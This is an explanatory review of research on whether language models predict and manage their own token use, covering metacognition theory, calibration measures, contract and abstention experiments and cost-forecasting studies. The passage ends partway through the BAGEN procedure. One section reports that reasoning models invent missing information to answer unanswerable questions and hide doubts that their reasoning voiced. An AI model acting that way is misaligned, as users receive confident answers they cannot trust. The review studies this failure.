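# Whether language models can monitor and control their own computation under a budget

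## What it means for a model to manage its own computation

A large language model writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It runs a large calculation for each token, so the number of tokens in its output is a fair measure of how much it has computed. Time and price also roughly follow this number, which is why *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026), a benchmark for planning under a shared token budget, treats output tokens as the counterpart of the hours a student spends studying.

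Users never read much of this output. Developers now train many models to reason in writing before they answer, and according to OpenAI's programming guide *Reasoning models*, the company hides these reasoning tokens but bills them as output. A 200-token answer that follows 4,000 tokens of reasoning therefore costs as much as a 4,200-token answer without reasoning. OpenAI also tells customers that the length of an input does not predict the length of the output, so users can't reliably estimate the cost from the length of their question.

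Step-by-step reasoning often improves a model's answers enough to justify the extra tokens. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, gave three small models questions in science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, and compared immediate answers with step-by-step ones. Llama-3-8B rose from 55.5 to 63.7 percent correct, using about 148 extra tokens per question, and the other two models gained five or six points. These models are now old, and current ones may write thousands of tokens where these wrote a hundred. More reasoning does not always help, however. *MetaCtrl* (2026) starts from the premise that models can overthink, but that too tight a limit hurts performance on hard problems that need longer reasoning.

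A budget is a fixed limit on how much computation a model may use on one problem or on several together, so the model has to choose where to use it. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes one case, in which a developer can tell a Claude model how many tokens it has for a whole job, including reasoning and tool use, and the model receives a running countdown. The model would then do well to estimate which parts of the job it can do and how many tokens each will take, and to divide its tokens accordingly.

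### Monitoring and control

The vocabulary for this comes from psychology, where metacognition means assessing and regulating one's own thinking. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) proposed a framework for human memory that most later work borrows. It divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a working model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the meta level making the object level start, continue or stop something. Nelson and Narens compare the pair to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. A speaker learns nothing about the other end by talking, so they treat monitoring as logically independent of control. Either can exist alone, and their diagrams include a mechanism that acts without feedback and a "spylike" one that has information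 about a system but no power over it.

In people, monitoring and control are connected, but not always with good results. Nelson and Narens report experiments in which students spent more time studying the items they had judged harder in advance. Yet when the experimenters told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it, the students later recalled only 49 percent of the items.

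For a language model, the object level is the work of solving a problem. The meta level is whatever processing produces forecasts about that work or determines how much of it to do, and it need not be a separate part of the model. A model monitors its computation, in the functional sense used here, if its forecasts or choices carry information about its own success or how much computation it uses. This does not imply consciousness or experience. Nelson and Narens likewise did not assume that people's introspective reports were accurate, and treated them as data to explain, much as an optical scientist studies a telescope's distortions. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), records the view that apparent metacognition in these models only replicates patterns in their training data. That may be true, but a forecast of computation that comes from such patterns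 is still useful as long as it is accurate.

Judgments also differ in when they are made. Nelson and Narens call a judgment prospective if it concerns a future memory test, even if the person makes it during or after study. This discussion follows Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, who define timing relative to the task itself. A prospective judgment comes before the work starts, a concurrent one during it, and a retrospective one afterwards. When a model states its confidence in a finished answer, it has already used the tokens, so the judgment can only help decide whether to submit the answer or try again. A concurrent judgment can end a failing attempt early and save the remaining tokens. To avoid the attempt altogether, the model has to judge before it begins, and the judgment has to take little computation, because a forecast that required solving the problem would save nothing. People seem able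 to make such quick forecasts in at least one setting. Nelson and Narens describe quiz-like tasks in which people can tell fairly accurately whether they will recall an answer, in less time than the recall itself takes.

### The value of computation

Nelson and Narens's framework describes how control works without fixing what good control would be. Research on rational metareasoning, the study of how an agent should decide what to think about and for how long, supplies a standard. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to 1968, when James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by the improvement in the final decision that one can expect from them. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this from the late 1980s into a working method. In the notation of De Sabbata and colleagues, the value of a computation *c*, for an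 agent with beliefs *b*, is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{P(b'\mid c)}\Big[\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[U(a')\mid b']-\max_{a}\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid b]\Big]-\mathrm{cost}(c)$$

*b′* is the agent's beliefs after the computation, and *U(a)* is the utility of action *a*. The bracket compares the best action after thinking with the best action now. The agent should keep thinking while some computation has positive value, and act when none does.

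Under this formula, further thinking is worthwhile only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points and a check deducts 1 point. A model has two candidate answers, one of which must be right. A is right with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The check is equally likely to raise A's probability to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. If it falls to 0.3, the model should switch to B, whose probability is then 0.7. The check therefore raises the model's chance of being right from 0.6 to an average of 0.8. That adds 2 expected points, or 1 after the deduction, so the model should make the check. Now suppose a weaker check would move A's probability to either 0.65 or 0.55. The model would submit A either way, so the check would add no expected points and the model would lose the 1 point deducted for it.

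Russell and Wefald first applied the idea to games. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) describes an Othello program that repeatedly performs the computation with the highest net value until none is positive, and then moves. Against a standard program searching six moves deep, it won six of eight games while examining about 76,000 positions to the opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show much about which program was stronger, but the sixtyfold reduction in positions examined is less likely to be due to luck.

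The difficult part is estimating a computation's value. The simplest method assumes that at most one more computation will follow, but Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that this assumption does not hold in general. Hay and colleagues explain that it tends to stop an agent too early because changing a decision often takes several steps, none of which would change it alone. In written reasoning, for example, a paragraph that sets up the equations may be indispensable even though it leaves the answer unchanged. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore uses a fuller definition, which counts the gain from a computation together with the best continuation, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Hay and colleagues also prove that an ideal agent's expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information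 divided by the cost of one computation. In the example above, certainty would add 4 points and each check subtracts 1, so an ideal agent would make at most four checks on average.

The penalty for computation need not be set per token. *Late but Valuable* (2026) applies the rule to simulated laboratory decisions, where the penalty for missing a deadline is the loss from taking the fallback action. When problems share a budget, the penalty for using a token on one problem is the benefit it could have brought on another. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity, except that the model has to estimate each item's weight itself.

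A model can come close to the standard without calculating anything like the formula. De Sabbata and colleagues trained models with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward was how much more probable a stretch of reasoning made the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. The trained models wrote 20 to 37 percent fewer tokens at about the same accuracy. Computing the reward requires the correct answer, which is available only during training, so the models can't compute it in use. They may have learned to estimate whether more reasoning is worth the extra tokens, or they may just have learned to write less.

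### Four conditions

The claim that a model jointly monitors and controls its computation rests on four premises:

1. The model predicts, before it starts, whether it will solve a problem and how many tokens that will take.
2. It can keep to a chosen amount of computation.
3. Its choices of what to attempt and how much to spend depend on its predictions.
4. That dependence improves its results under the budget.

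Prediction is a form of monitoring, keeping to a set amount of computation is a form of control, and the dependence requirement connects them by making the model's use of computation depend on its predictions. Improvement is also required because acting on predictions can make results worse. An overconfident model may spend its whole budget on a problem it can't solve, when dividing the budget evenly would have let it solve a different one. A model with rough predictions can still meet all four requirements if it does better by acting on them than by ignoring them, and the value of computation measures how much better it could have done.

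Researchers can test prediction by asking a model to forecast how many tokens it will need, and control by asking for answers of a given length. High scores on both tests do not show that a model manages its own computation, because it may not use its predictions to decide how many tokens to use. For example, two models might have a budget of 4,000 tokens for a pair of problems, one that needs 1,000 and one that needs 3,000. Models A and B both predict these numbers exactly, and both can stop at any length they are given. Model A splits the budget equally, so it solves the first problem with 1,000 tokens to spare but runs out two-thirds of the way through the second. Model B follows its predictions, allots 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and solves both. Both models get perfect scores when prediction and control are tested separately, so no combination of those scores can distinguish them.

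Even a joint test can miss the difference if the budget is the wrong size. Suppose Model A always splits the budget evenly between two problems and cannot move unused tokens from one to the other, while Model B first gives the problem that needs fewer tokens what it needs, then does the same for the other if enough tokens remain.

| Budget (tokens) | Solved by A, equal split | Solved by B, following predictions |
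|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 to 1,999 | 0 | 1 |
| 2,000 to 3,999 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 to 5,999 | 1 | 2 |
| 6,000 or more | 2 | 2 |

A model that ignores its own forecasts looks as good as one that uses them when it has 3,000 or 6,000 tokens. There is evidence that this failure occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues conclude from existing studies that language models have a limited ability to judge their own performance in advance, and that these judgments generally do not lead to reliable changes in strategy.

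### Three look-alikes

Models tend to write more on harder problems, but this is not necessarily evidence of planning. De Sabbata and colleagues found the pattern in every model and method they tried, including those without their special training. They noted that the worked examples in their prompts likely contributed, since these had longer reasoning for harder questions and the models could copy that pattern. A model with such a fixed habit doesn't need to forecast how much reasoning a problem will take, because its text can get longer as it works through the difficulties.

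Fan and colleagues tested whether models plan their token use or only react to difficulty by giving seven models mathematics exams with one token budget shared across the questions. Harder questions received more tokens, but the correlation fell from 0.33 in exams of five questions to 0.11 in exams of twenty, where the budget was tighter. They took this as a sign that the models reacted to difficulty once they had started a question and had not decided in advance to give it more tokens. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a good planner short of tokens would also give up on questions that need many tokens, which would lower the correlation too. A better reason to doubt that the models were planning is that the tokens they used on a question had little relation to the points it carried, with a correlation that never rose above 0.11.

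A habit can produce the ideal result by accident. A model that always gives a quarter of its budget to the first problem and the rest to the second will solve both problems in the example above if the one that needs less computation comes first. If the order is reversed, it solves only one, whereas Model B solves both in either order.

An outside scheduler can also make a model appear to manage its budget well. *MetaCtrl* uses a separate controller to regulate the reasoning model. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta point to serving systems that predict how long each request will run and order the queue for speed, without using the model's own judgment of what it can solve. Such arrangements may use tokens very well, but that efficiency is a property of the whole system. In mixed cases, a harness, the software around a model that decides when to call it, retry or stop, might ask the model to forecast how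 much computation each task will need, then divide the budget using the model's forecasts.

Software can also cut a model off. *Budgets*, a tutorial from Anthropic (Avilla, 2026), shows how to cap what an unattended agent may spend in one session. The platform adds up the cost, and the session goes idle when the total reaches the cap. Spending stays near the cap even if the model can't predict its own costs, so it isn't evidence that the model is managing them. The reasoning effort settings that many providers offer, such as low or high, raise a similar problem because the user chooses the level. Anthropic's advisory task budgets are more informative because the model can overrun them and has to decide what to drop. However, a countdown tracks how much of the budget the model has used, so the model only has to judge how much the remaining work will need.

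## Predicting success before starting

Most research on whether language models can assess their own abilities has asked them to rate finished answers. To get a forecast before the attempt, researchers can show the model a problem, tell it not to solve the problem yet, and ask for a probability of success. They can also ask whether it will answer correctly and measure the probability it assigns to "yes" as the next token. Or they can let it accept or decline the task, with a penalty for failure, and infer its confidence from the choice.

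Reasoning models complicate all of these methods because they can solve a short problem in hidden text before replying, then report the result instead of forecasting it. Researchers can prevent this by turning off the reasoning or by setting tasks too long to finish in one stretch of reasoning.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its problems that the model solved:

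$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of problems in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of problems, acc(*b*) is the share of problems in the bin that the model solved, and conf(*b*) is its average forecast for them. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. Overconfidence, a cruder measure, is the average forecast over all problems minus the share solved.

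Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Suppose Models C and D each attempt ten problems and solve six.

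| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the six problems it solves | 60% | 95% |
| Forecast for the four problems it fails | 60% | 85% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Model C's average forecast is correct, but its forecasts don't distinguish the problems it will solve from those it will fail. Model D's forecasts are far too high, since it fails every problem to which it gives 85 percent, but they rank the problems perfectly. With enough tokens for only six attempts, Model D could pick the right six, while Model C would have to choose at random. But if Model D attempted every problem to which it gave a better than even chance, it would attempt all ten, including those it fails.

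Miscalibration is easier to fix than an inability to distinguish successes from failures. A developer with a record of Model D's results can learn to treat a forecast of 85 percent as a sign of failure, but relabelling can't help with Model C, because its forecasts are all the same. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made this kind of correction to a system that predicted whether Gemma3-27B's answers were right. Its calibration error fell from 0.029 to 0.016, while its AUROC stayed at 0.865.

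AUROC also depends on which problems are in the test. If a test mixes trivial exercises with impossible ones, almost any forecaster will score well. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative from psychology, the M-ratio, which adjusts for how well the subject does on the task. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings capture all the information behind the answers. The method typically needs answers in a fixed format, so it is hard to apply to open-ended work such as programming.

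Work on language models forecasting their own success goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to estimate their chance of knowing a question's answer before they saw any proposed answer, a quantity known as P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". The models did this well, and the skill partly carried over to other tasks, although calibration was worse on new ones. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant source document or a hint for solving a mathematical word problem, as it should, since both make success more likely.

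### Coding tasks and contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested off-the-shelf models without training them to forecast. They showed Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 Python tasks, warned them that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake, and asked only for their chance of success as a percentage. They had the models attempt the tasks in separate runs and set the reasoning budget to zero throughout.

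Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' predictions were better than chance at separating the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Models with greater general capability were not reliably better at predicting their success. Among Claude models, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed to separate the tasks better, but most of them still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend with capability.

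The researchers then put money on the forecasts, at least in the models' prompts. A model received nine job offers in a row, each for one coding task. It could decline, or accept and earn $1 for correct code and lose $1 for incorrect code. Earlier offers and results stayed in view. To fix the odds, Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, and arranged them in all 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Half of all contracts were therefore solvable, and the expected profit on each was

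$$\tfrac12\,(\text{share of solvable contracts accepted})-\tfrac12\,(\text{share of unsolvable contracts accepted})$$

in dollars. Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract. A model that accepts 95 percent of the solvable contracts and 85 percent of the unsolvable ones earns 5 cents. If it became choosier and accepted 70 and 30 percent, it would earn 20 cents. Overconfidence can thus waste whatever discrimination a model has.

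The experiment confirmed this. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate despite its failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but its AUROC did not improve, so it was no better at telling which tasks it could do. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also gained a lot, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. Every model continued to predict a success rate above 50 percent.

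Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the accept-or-decline choices followed the stated probabilities. An agent with wealth *w* and utility function *u* should be indifferent to a contract when its probability of success equals the threshold *p_T* in

$$p_T\,u(w+1)+(1-p_T)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

An agent that cares only about average profit has a threshold of 0.5, and one that dislikes risk has a higher threshold. Such thresholds accounted for nearly all the choices. All the models were averse to risk, which helps explain why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's stated confidence led to a large drop in acceptances. The researchers take the fit as support for the claim that stated confidence guides the decision. But the prompt asked for the probability and then the decision on a single line, so a model could produce this fit just by writing a decision that agreed with the number before it.

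To test longer tasks, the researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix an issue in a software repository. They allowed 70 tool calls per task and asked for a new forecast after each one. Most of these forecasts were made during the task rather than before it, but they show whether familiarity with a task improves prediction. It helped most models little, and only four of the ten discriminated significantly better after finishing than after the first call. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved their discrimination, and then rose slowly on the tasks they were failing as well. An agent that grows more confident during a failing attempt is poorly equipped to decide when to stop spending its budget on it.

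In this study, the researchers could leave reasoning on, and they expected it to help. The reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and some did worse. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 predict their own success.

### Declining questions that have no answer

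Models can also decline to answer without being offered the option, by saying that a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rested on a false premise, some had no known answer, and others lacked necessary information. It created the last kind by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. It measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A smaller language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time.

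Model size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by an average of 24 percent in two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, compared with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the same training had improved accuracy on answerable questions. The models often invented the missing information and used it to produce an answer.

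Extra computation did not fix this failure to abstain. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but it abstained no more often on one dataset of incomplete mathematics problems and less often on another. Changing the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. In many cases, models expressed doubt in their written reasoning but not in their final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which register internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

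Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards reduce abstention because they favour definite answers. In saved versions of one model, Tülu 3, abstention fell after the training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits this explanation. A prompt describing when to abstain raised the abstention rate for both kinds of model, so part of the problem seems to be that models don't decline to answer by default.

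AbstentionBench only partly tests self-prediction. A model could notice that a problem lacks a number by reading carefully, without knowing anything about its own abilities. The model also abstains after it has reasoned, when it has already used the tokens. The benchmark matters for budgets mainly because a model that fails to recognise an unanswerable question may use many tokens on it.

### Training models to forecast their own accuracy

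Training might improve models' poor forecasts. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model learned to predict the probability that its original version assigned to the correct option when answering without step-by-step reasoning. They held back whole topics for testing. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

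Part of that rise may come from a change of method. Before training, the researchers asked the model to state its forecast as a number, but after training they read the forecast from an added output layer. The training also left the modified network unable to answer questions, so a working system would need both the original model and the forecaster built from it.

The more interesting finding concerns what the forecasters had learned. Yax and colleagues compared the forecasts with accuracy and also with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on a single option:

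$$\mathrm{Con}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

*H(p)* is the entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Consistency can be high even when accuracy is low. For example, a model that gives 97 percent probability to one wrong option out of four, and 1 percent to each of the others, has a consistency of about 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01.

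On questions close to the training data, the forecasts followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic, they correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On more distant topics, the forecasts followed consistency more closely. On medical questions from new specialities, the same model's forecasts correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It badly overestimated its chances on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic also switched from following accuracy to following consistency when they were moved to science or medicine.

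Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition because the forecaster detects a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to the knowledge of an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. On this reading, the training produced some self-knowledge, but only of how consistently the model would answer. That knowledge doesn't help predict confident mistakes, so a planner that relied on it would use tokens on problems the model would consistently get wrong. Accuracy tracking did predict such mistakes, but it was closer to a record of past results and didn't carry over to unfamiliar subjects.

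Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained forecasts for tasks with many steps. The agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, stated with each action the probability *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. Its reward included the term 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected value of this term is

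$$1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

which is highest when *c* equals *p*, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating. In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Discrimination improved much less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising by 0.05 to 0.10. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. For deciding which tasks deserve part of a budget, recognising the hard tasks is the more useful skill.

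### Whether a good forecast is self-knowledge

A forecast can be accurate without using any information specific to the model that makes it. When Hathidara scored forecasts at every step of recorded attempts, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld and 0.86 in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The trained agent's stated confidence reached 0.68 and 0.72. The agent beat the formula in a simulated online shop, and its confidence still had some predictive value in all three settings after Hathidara controlled for step number and output length. Even so, a high score over a whole attempt may largely reflect how long the attempt has been going on.

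A prediction made before the model starts can't use the step number, but it can use features of the question, such as its length or topic, that may be related to difficulty. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) estimates how much such features contribute to predictions of when a model will make things up. When its method controls for them, the part of these predictions that depends on the model is substantially smaller than earlier studies had reported.

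A more direct test is to have another model make the forecast. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, correctly. It was right 77.6 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama3-70B, was right 78.2 percent of the time. These figures alone are weak evidence because Llama3-70B gets 78.3 percent of MMLU right, so always predicting a correct answer would do about as well. In a more persuasive experiment, they trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models and another on the record of Llama3.1-8B alone. The copy trained on eight models judged Llama3.1-8B's answers better, with an AUROC of 0.890 against 0.857. Both copies saw the finished answers, so this isn't advance prediction, but it suggests that much of what makes a question hard is common to many models.

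Overlap in which questions models get right can hide self-knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models both succeeded or both failed on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a prediction of one model's success is often right for another. The study compared simple classifiers that predict a model's success from its own internal state after it reads a question with classifiers that use a different model's state. Over all questions, the model's own state gave little or no advantage. On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, it gave an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions but still none for mathematics. This would make sense if models store different facts, while any model's internal state reflects how hard a mathematics problem is.

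The contract experiment could not have detected this kind of knowledge, because Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that all their models had solved or all had failed. A model could have earned the maximum by judging how hard each task was for models in general. The same judgment would often be enough for a planner, which would go wrong mainly on problems where the model is unusually strong or weak.

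Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested self-knowledge through behaviour rather than confidence ratings. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose past results are in the prompt. To maximise the team's score, the model should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the others. Ackerman compared these choices with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test, controlling for topic, question length and, where available, human ratings of difficulty. Many models still tended to keep the questions they could answer, and newer ones did so more. The effect was small, with a partial correlation (the correlation after these controls) of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, and few models showed it on all four. The true ability may be somewhat greater, since some models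 were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record.

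## Predicting the cost of one's own work

A model can be almost sure it will solve a problem without knowing how many tokens it will need. Adding a long column of figures is easy but takes many steps, while a riddle may take one line if the model sees the trick. A planner needs to predict both the chance of success and the number of tokens, because the problem it is most likely to solve isn't always the best use of its tokens. With 3,000 tokens left, a model could use them all on one problem that it has a 90 percent chance of solving, or use 1,000 on each of three problems that it has a 50 percent chance of solving. On average, it would solve 1.5 problems if it tried the three and 0.9 if it tried the one.

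However, models tend to use more tokens when they fail. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as they worked on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. There were 230 tasks that every model solved and 100 that every model failed. The models generally used more tokens on the tasks they all failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more per task, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest this is probably because models can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them, so they keep exploring and retrying. A model that wrongly expects to succeed will therefore tend to underestimate how many tokens it will use.

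### Why an agent's costs are hard to foresee

An agent calls a model repeatedly. After each call, software runs the tool the model chose, such as a file viewer or a test, and adds the result to the conversation. The next call sends the whole conversation back to the model, so the user pays again for everything the agent has read so far. Output tokens are a good measure of cost for a single answer, but they are a small part of the tokens an agent uses. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue et al., 2026) found that input made up 99 percent of the tokens when GPT-5.4 worked on SWE-bench Verified.

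They describe the effect of rereading with a simple identity. Suppose a stretch of work A starts with *L_A* tokens of input and adds *g_A* tokens to the conversation. The next stretch, B, consists of *n_B* calls and costs

$$C_B=n_B\,(L_A+g_A)+b_B$$

where *b_B* covers the text the model writes during B and the rereading of whatever B itself adds. The product *n_B g_A* is the cost of rereading what the agent picked up in A. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file and then makes 20 more calls, rereading the file costs 100,000 tokens. If it makes 40 more calls, the same file costs 200,000. To forecast its total, the agent has to foresee how much text it will read and also how long it will keep working afterwards.

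Providers charge much less for text that the model has already processed. Bai and colleagues found that, even with this discount, rereading such text was the largest part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's dollar cost in every phase of the work.

Token use also varies by chance, which makes it even harder to predict. Bai and colleagues ran every model four times on every task. The run with the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run with the fewest, and some runs used 30 times as many as others on the same task. Accuracy rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the run with the second fewest, then levelled off. The high-token runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Because of this variation, a forecaster can predict the average token use or a range, but not the exact number for a single run.

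### Forecasts before the work starts

To test whether agents could predict their own token use, Bai and colleagues gave them the same tasks and tools but told them to estimate how many tokens the repair would take instead of making it. An agent could inspect the code and run existing tests first. The researchers asked for separate estimates of input and output tokens for each phase, and their prompt included a worked example written by a person. Each model made three predictions per task.

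The forecasts predicted actual token use only weakly. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so its forecasts accounted for about 15 percent of the variation. Kimi-K2 reached 0.38 for input tokens. The other models predicted input less well than output, as one would expect if rereading is the main source of uncertainty.

All eight models also underestimated their costs. The error was worst for input, where the forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use rose into the millions. The worked example helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the only models that still followed the instructions reliably without it, even though it ended with a forecast of 1.25 million input tokens that a model could have copied with small changes. When the researchers removed the example, both models underestimated even more, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and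 0.21.

Some forecasts also use too many tokens to be useful. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many on the forecast as on the task, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many.

SWE-bench Verified also includes human experts' estimates of how long each repair would take a developer. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.32 with token use (Kendall's tau, which compares how two measures order pairs of tasks). Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Bai and colleagues call this a weak relationship. However, Kendall's tau usually gives lower values than the ordinary correlation they used for the models' forecasts, so the human estimates may have predicted token use about as well as the models did.

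Poor forecasts could mean that models know little about their own costs, or that costs are hard for anyone to predict. Ouyang and colleagues provide a way to separate these explanations. They collected 11,712 runs by six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on software repairs, search questions, a multiple-choice exam and questions about long documents. They compared each model's own forecast with four predictors trained on past runs, including their own system, TokenCast. The baseline forecast was the median cost of past runs by the same model on the same kind of task.

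On the software repairs, the models' forecasts had average errors 12 to 22 percent smaller than the baseline's, even though the models had no record of past runs. The trained predictors did no better overall. Across 24 combinations of model and task set, the model's own forecast was the most accurate in ten, TokenCast's in nine and another predictor's in five. Much of the error in forecasts made before the work starts therefore seems to come from the task rather than from a particular weakness in self-assessment.

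The models did worse at estimating how uncertain their forecasts were, which a forecaster can do even when it can't predict the exact token use. Ouyang and colleagues asked them for the 5th and 95th percentiles of their likely token use. This range should contain the actual figure 90 percent of the time, but did so only 52.7 percent of the time. TokenCast's ranges, which the researchers had adjusted using separate tasks, were about twice as wide and contained the actual figure 82 percent of the time. Three of the six models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, used their lowest reasoning setting and might do better with more reasoning.

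When the unit is time instead of tokens, the bias of leading models can reverse. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks. GPT-5's typical estimate was six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, while two small open models tended to guess too low. GPT-5's estimates still had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual times, so they partly predicted which tasks would take longer. When the task that looked harder finished sooner, GPT-5 ordered only 2 of 11 pairs correctly, though that is too few pairs to show much. The other three models were close to chance. GPT-4o's estimates were no better after it had done the tasks, when it put ones that had taken 8 seconds at about 42.

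Garikaparthi argues that models learn from their training data how long tasks take people but have no access to their own speed, which depends on hardware and network delays. A model could therefore misjudge its running time badly and still predict its token use well. But the opposite biases in the two estimates suggest that models know little about how long their own work takes or how many tokens it uses.

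### Asking for a range at every step

A forecast made at the start can't use what the agent learns along the way. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, therefore asked for a new one after each turn. They tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all with reasoning set to low or off, in four environments:

- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck, with a budget of 2,500 tokens
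- Search-R1, a set of questions that can take several searches to answer, with a budget of 3,500 tokens
- SWE-bench, with software repairs of up to 160 turns
- Warehouse, a simulated supply business that has to reach a cash target within limits on spending, time and storage

The procedure has four steps:

1. The agent attempts the task with no budget constraint, while software records each turn, its cost and the final outcome.
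2. For every turn except the last, the researchers show the same model the record up to that point, with a budget and a summary of what it has used so far.
3. The model gives a lower and an upper bound for the remaining cost, or answers "impossible" if it expects not to finish within the budget.
4. The researchers compare the answer with the rest of the recorded run.

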